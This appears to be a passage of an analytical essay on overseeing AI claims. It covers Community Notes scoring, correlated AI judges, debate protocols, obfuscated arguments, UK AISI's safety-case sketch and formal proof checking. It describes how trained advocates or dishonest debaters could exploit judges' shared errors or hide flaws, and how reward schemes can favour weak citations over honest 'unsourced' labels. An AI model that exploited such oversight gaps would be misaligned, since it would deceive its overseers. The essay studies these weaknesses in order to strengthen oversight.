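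One filter does examine evidence. For posts with pictures or video, it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited page. If a note says a photograph is old, for example, the page must contain that exact photograph. The filter therefore tests whether the cited page supports the note, but it covers only certain claims and relies on an AI model.

In that month, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. Across all AI and human writers, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note by a human, and 30% had none by an AI writer. AI writers have therefore added a good deal of coverage, but they have also concentrated the work among fewer contributors. Indicator counted eight AI contributors who wrote 50.3% of visible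 notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. SpaceXAI now runs both the scoring system and its largest writer, so independent access to the data is an important safeguard against capture. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code.

Comparisons of AI and human notes give different answers:

| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
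| Li and Bakker, one AI writer and human notes on the same posts | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. AI writers could write notes only on posts that users had already flagged, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. It then collected more ratings, and notes with more ratings score higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18).

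The larger analysis covers 108,169 ratings of 2,946 notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, left-leaning raters about 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher.

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026. Revisions generally improved the scores, but only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes attracted fewer raters (a median of 5, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones), and their raters were more polarised. Most people who rated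 a first version never returned to rate the second.

Nearly half of the volunteers' suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment.

### What agreement across a divide measures

A high note intercept means that people with opposed viewpoints found the note helpful. This is evidence that the note is true if raters' errors come mainly from partisanship, because the two sides then err in opposite directions and the factor term accounts for much of their disagreement. Wikipedia's politically mixed teams of editors may benefit from a similar effect.

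The model can't remove an error that both sides share. Suppose everyone in the two-camp example overrates the first note by 0.10 because it repeats a popular misconception. Approval rises from 80% to 90% in one camp and from 20% to 30% in the other. The factor stays at 0.30, and the intercept rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The algorithm has counted the misconception as helpfulness, so X shows the note. A rater pool split between left and right may have no useful split on a question about statistics or chemistry.

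A true, well-sourced note can also go unshown because one camp dislikes its conclusion. The R Street Institute found that X showed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics, compared with 8.9% of those on all topics. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites researchers who think the algorithm can't moderate the most polarised content, perhaps by design. ISD suggests that more notes on controversial posts could erode the trust that makes the system work.

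Approval can also rise without a rise in accuracy. Raters in Li and Bakker's study preferred the AI notes, but among critical ratings they tagged 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as "incorrect", a difference that could be due to chance. The AI notes did better on tone and sources, and worse on whether the post needed a note. Miller and colleagues trained and filtered the Community Writer for predicted approval, and they report ratings, views and speed but no independent measure of accuracy. Such a measure would be useful because training in Wen and colleagues' experiment raised approval but left accuracy almost unchanged.

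Opposed raters may be most useful for finding omissions, which checkers of single citations do badly. "Missing key points" was the most common complaint in Li and Bakker's data, at about 44% of critical ratings for both AI and human notes. Someone who dislikes a conclusion has a reason to look for what is missing. A protocol could first have a checker confirm that each source supports its claim, then ask raters from opposed camps whether the answer omits anything important. Raters who report an omission would have to name the missing source so that the checker could examine it too.

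### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Replacing human raters with models would remove the shortage of ratings and most of the delay. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes notes for the whole internet, written by AI and shown as soon as a classifier predicts that a broad consensus of readers would find them helpful. Readers' actual reactions would later be used to check the classifier. Until then, the safeguard would depend on the models' predictions, so it would be weaker if different models made the same mistakes.

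Suppose two judges each accept a false claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

P(both accept) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each of two judges accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20%, the same as one judge alone, when they always err together.

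Some experiments on checking suggest that the correlation is substantial. When Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model vote on rumours, more than half of the rumours were still accepted. Copies of one model can be expected to share errors, but Hobbs and Hinson's three readers came from different companies. Based on the readers' individual rates, a simple majority vote would have had a balanced accuracy of about 87% if their errors had been independent, but GauntletScore did no better than the best reader alone. This evidence is indirect, because GauntletScore doesn't take a simple majority vote of all three readers and wrong labels in the benchmark make good readers appear to err together.

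Telling one copy of a model to judge as a conservative and another as a liberal wouldn't solve the problem. The two copies might disagree about politics but misread a table in the same way, and an algorithm like X's would count their agreement as a sign of quality. The Community Writer has a related weakness, because versions of Grok both write the notes and do some of the filtering. Human raters can still catch what Grok misses.

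Before relying on a panel, developers can measure how much its judges' mistakes overlap. They would give each candidate judge the same set of claims known to be true or false, including false claims written by an advocate trained to win, and count how often two judges accept the same false one. Two judges with 80% accuracy and little overlap could be safer than two with 85% accuracy that fail on the same claims. Developers would need to repeat the measurement after each round of training, because rewarding an advocate for convincing the whole panel will steer it toward the mistakes the judges share.

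## Claims that no published source supports

Every safeguard described so far needs a source. A checker compares a claim with a passage, an opponent quotes the sentence that the advocate left out, and opposed raters look for the missing study. If nobody has published anything on the question, the ruling is always "not supported", whether the claim is true or false.

The existence of claims that no published source supports is a serious objection to the whole design, because a system that knows more than people is most valuable, and hardest to oversee, where people have published nothing. Some of these claims are scientific discoveries, but many are mundane. For example, a company can't look up whether the contract its AI system drafted this morning contains a loophole. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that misplaced commas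 have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and that paying experts to read every line of every draft would make training far too expensive.

### Wikipedia's rule against original research

Wikipedia's no original research policy, in its 2024 wording, excludes facts, allegations and ideas for which no reliable published source exists. The sources an editor cites must also be directly related to the article's topic.

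This policy also bans combining sources to reach a new conclusion, even if a sentence only implies it. Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox*, a draft of the policy, gives the example of a sentence that says the United Nations aims to keep the peace and then adds that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Each half could have a good source, but together they suggest that the organisation has failed, a conclusion that may appear in neither source. Someone else could argue from the same facts that there would have been more wars without it.

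Wikipedia loses little by excluding claims that no published source supports. Its volunteers don't have to judge strangers' theories, and they can add a discovery once somebody else has published it. A protocol for judging AI claims would lose much more. Most research combines earlier results to reach a conclusion that none of them states, so the same rule would reject an AI system's best work along with its mistakes.

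### Penalise the claim or let it pass

Evans and colleagues describe a dilemma over whether to penalise claims that evaluators can't verify or let them pass. The dilemma is hardest where nothing has been published. A judge who rules on published support automatically penalises such claims.

Suppose a system makes 100 claims that nobody can verify, and 90 are true. Rejecting them all loses 90 true claims, while accepting them all lets through 10 false ones. Accepting them is better if a false claim does less than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. But nobody can measure the share of these claims that are true, and it would probably fall if training rewarded every such claim. Under either policy, the judge accepts true and false claims at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about which claims are true.

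Besides using trusted systems as evaluators, Evans and colleagues suggest checking that a system's developers trained it by a method known to produce truthful systems. The simplest hope is that a system trained to be truthful on questions people can check will stay truthful on questions they can't check, but Evans and colleagues consider this very unclear.

### Checking one step of a long argument

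A judge who can't assess a new claim as a whole may still be able to assess each step of the argument for it. Wikipedia's policy already allows this on a small scale by exempting simple calculations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. An AI system searches the literature and discards studies with clear methodological flaws. It keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combines their results statistically. No source states the combined result, so it would count as original research on Wikipedia, but a person could check every step.

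Checking them all would take too long. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks only one. The simplest version works like this:

1. Debater A writes out every step of its work, ending with the answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, together with the earlier steps on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps. If the disputed step is correct given the earlier ones, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

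Some steps depend on information from outside the argument, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. For these, the judge consults an oracle, which in computer science means a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden. Here the oracle represents human judgment or other outside feedback, such as a search result. One of its answers could be that a passage supports a claim, so source-grounded adjudication would fit inside this protocol.

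If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, a dishonest B has no error to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of questions the judge asks the oracle doesn't grow with T. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 follow-up, studies protocols with a single prover and no opposing debater.

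People often disagree about questions such as whether a study is flawed, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. A might state that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. If B disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. In the published protocol it is about

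ratings = 192 × (150K)² × ln 100

K measures how much small errors in the oracle's probabilities can change the final answer. It is small if the answer is an average of many people's opinions, and large if the answer depends on whether an odd number of them said yes. For K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so a real implementation might need far fewer ratings, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

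The proof also covers only reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. It therefore saves a lot of work on long arguments, but it doesn't help with a step that no person can follow.

The proof also doesn't settle what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. Suppose people systematically misjudge 1% of steps, and an argument has 1,000 steps. On average, a dishonest A then has ten places to put an error that the judge will approve. If the misjudged steps are scattered at random, the chance that it has none is about 0.004%. A wrong source would have the same effect as a wrong human judgment.

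### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate works because an honest opponent can redo A's work. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computation. For example, suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. B can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so B knows that at least one of the statements is false. But finding which one would mean factoring the number, which is far beyond published methods. If exactly one range contains a factor and B has to name it, B will guess wrong 99.9% of the time and lose to a false argument.

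The judge could run the same quick test in this example, but many false claims have no such test. A long list of footnotes is a lesser problem, because an opponent with enough time can work through 1,609 of them.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched how debate could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch is for an AI system that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would have taken a person 5 to 15 days in 2025. It relies on prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and the estimator gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one.

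In the prime number example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the ranges were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were free of factors would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so A's argument would no longer be convincing. But if the estimator gave each range 99.99%, the chance would be about 90%. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate would reverse the conclusion.

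UK AISI's sketch assumes this doesn't happen, a condition it calls stability. When a question is unstable, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves the overseer without a ruling.

### What the sketch assumes about people

The sketch also depends on good enough human judgments at the end of each chain of argument. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones won't, because the debaters can learn to exploit them. The sketch therefore assumes that people's systematic error is limited, and that the model that imitates their judgments in training adds only limited systematic error.

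UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. In mathematics, researchers could check judges' answers against known ones, but people who judge well there may judge badly elsewhere. In subjects without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss others. Nobody yet knows how low the error has to be. UK AISI suggests giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Sources are one such tool, since a judge who reads a passage depends less on prior beliefs. However, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators made shared mistakes even with the passage in front of them.

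Correct steps can also lead to a false conclusion if a word changes its meaning between them. Someone could cite one study in which "error" means any slip and another in which it means a slip that harmed a patient, and then compare the two totals. UK AISI notes that judges who see only the smallest claims might miss this, and that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent it. Wikipedia's ban on combining sources prevents it, but also excludes valid combinations. A protocol that allows valid combinations should make the debaters define their terms once and let an opponent object to any later change.

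UK AISI acknowledges that its argument isn't very strong with current techniques. It also limits the sketch to settings where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

### Proofs that a program can check

Some claims can be checked without a source or a human judge. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

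The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger grids, both formulas contain an enormous number of products, but the determinant has a shortcut that needs only about n³ operations for a grid with n rows. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

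No earlier publication could have supported this claim, so a judge limited to published sources would have rejected it on the day it appeared. Lean checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Obfuscating an argument therefore doesn't help it pass, and it doesn't matter whether the system that wrote the proof is honest.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. If someone had defined "no shortcut" as "more than n² operations", Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker theorem. Comparing the two statements is like checking a claim against a passage, and the formal statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But the reader needs to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong definition.

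Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their theorem about raters who disagree, but the Lean protocol uses a different source of randomness and different constants from the printed one. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

Few claims outside mathematics and software can be stated precisely in formal terms. Nobody can define in Lean what makes a contract fair or a trial free of serious flaws. Direct checks other than formal proof are often available, though. An overseer can run a program on test cases, and Evans and colleagues note that scientists can use a laboratory experiment to check a protein shape predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. These checks are less conclusive than a proof, since a program can pass every test and still fail on another input. Where such a check is feasible, it should take priority over a citation because it tests the claim itself.

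### Labelling a claim as unsourced

A protocol can also reject only the claims that sources contradict, and label claims that no source addresses as "unsourced" without ruling on whether they are true.

Evans and colleagues' allowance for hedged answers works in a similar way. They defend it by arguing that people need to hear alternative views to correct a mistaken consensus. But they also see a risk that systems might surround everything with caveats that users learn to ignore, as they ignore terms of service, and a risk that a skilled deceiver might mislead people despite the caveats. As a partial remedy for deception, a system that contradicts the consensus could be required to state what the consensus is.

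In training, the label also needs a reward. Suppose a claim whose citation passes the check earns 1 point, an "unsourced" label earns 0.2, and a citation that fails the check costs 1 point. If a weak citation has a chance s of passing, attaching it earns

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

on average. The system then does better to attach a weak citation than to admit that it has no source whenever s is above 0.6. GauntletScore, the commercial checker, accepted about 23% of unsupported claims on its benchmark, so honest labelling would pay against claims like those. A trained advocate might push the figure much higher.

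Raising the penalty to 4 points would raise the threshold to 0.84, but it would also penalize good citations. GauntletScore accepted only about 82% of supported claims, so a genuine citation would earn 0.82 − 4 × 0.18, or about 0.1 points on average. The system would then score higher by labeling a well-sourced claim "unsourced". Developers need a checker that makes fewer mistakes on both supported and unsupported claims, because adjusting the penalty alone can't fix this.

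Labelling a claim as unsupported is useful when somebody can investigate it later or manage without it. It doesn't help an overseer who must decide today whether to sign a contract that depends on the claim. The cautious choice is then to refuse, which does the same harm as rejecting the claim if it is true.

### A discovery that may not have been new

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, and the new enzyme system also comes with an array of DNA repeats. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching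 more than 200,000 genetic sequences. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre then said the finding matched his team's work at the University of Copenhagen. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from what his team had told it.

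Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. CNN reported in October that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic's reply about publications and Mestre's account of his team's work can both be true. Anthropic's announcement combines several claims, and each needs different evidence:

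| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The enzymes occur alongside the DNA repeats | Examining the same sequences again |
| The system has a particular function | Laboratory experiments |
| Nobody had published a description of it | A thorough literature search |
| Nobody had found it before | Dated records, including unpublished ones |
| Claude needed only high-level direction | Logs of the agents' work and of the instructions people gave them |

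A literature search can support "we found no published description", but "novel" usually suggests more. A judge limited to published sources cannot learn about four years of unpublished work. Now that the announcement is public, a careless checker could cite it as a source for the system's novelty. A protocol should therefore not count a claimant's own announcement as evidence that its finding is new.

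The relevant records exist, but the two sides in the dispute hold them. The Copenhagen team should have its notes and drafts, and Anthropic should have the agents' logs and information about what went into training. An outside body with access to both sets of records could compare their dates and contents, and the protocol could then admit its findings as a source.

Researchers can also prepare for such disputes without publishing early. They can compute a cryptographic hash of a draft, a short code that doesn't reveal the text, and deposit it with a service that records the date. If they later release the draft, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed by that date. This would settle whether the researchers had written down the finding before the company announced it, but not whether the draft was correct or whether an AI system had learned from it.
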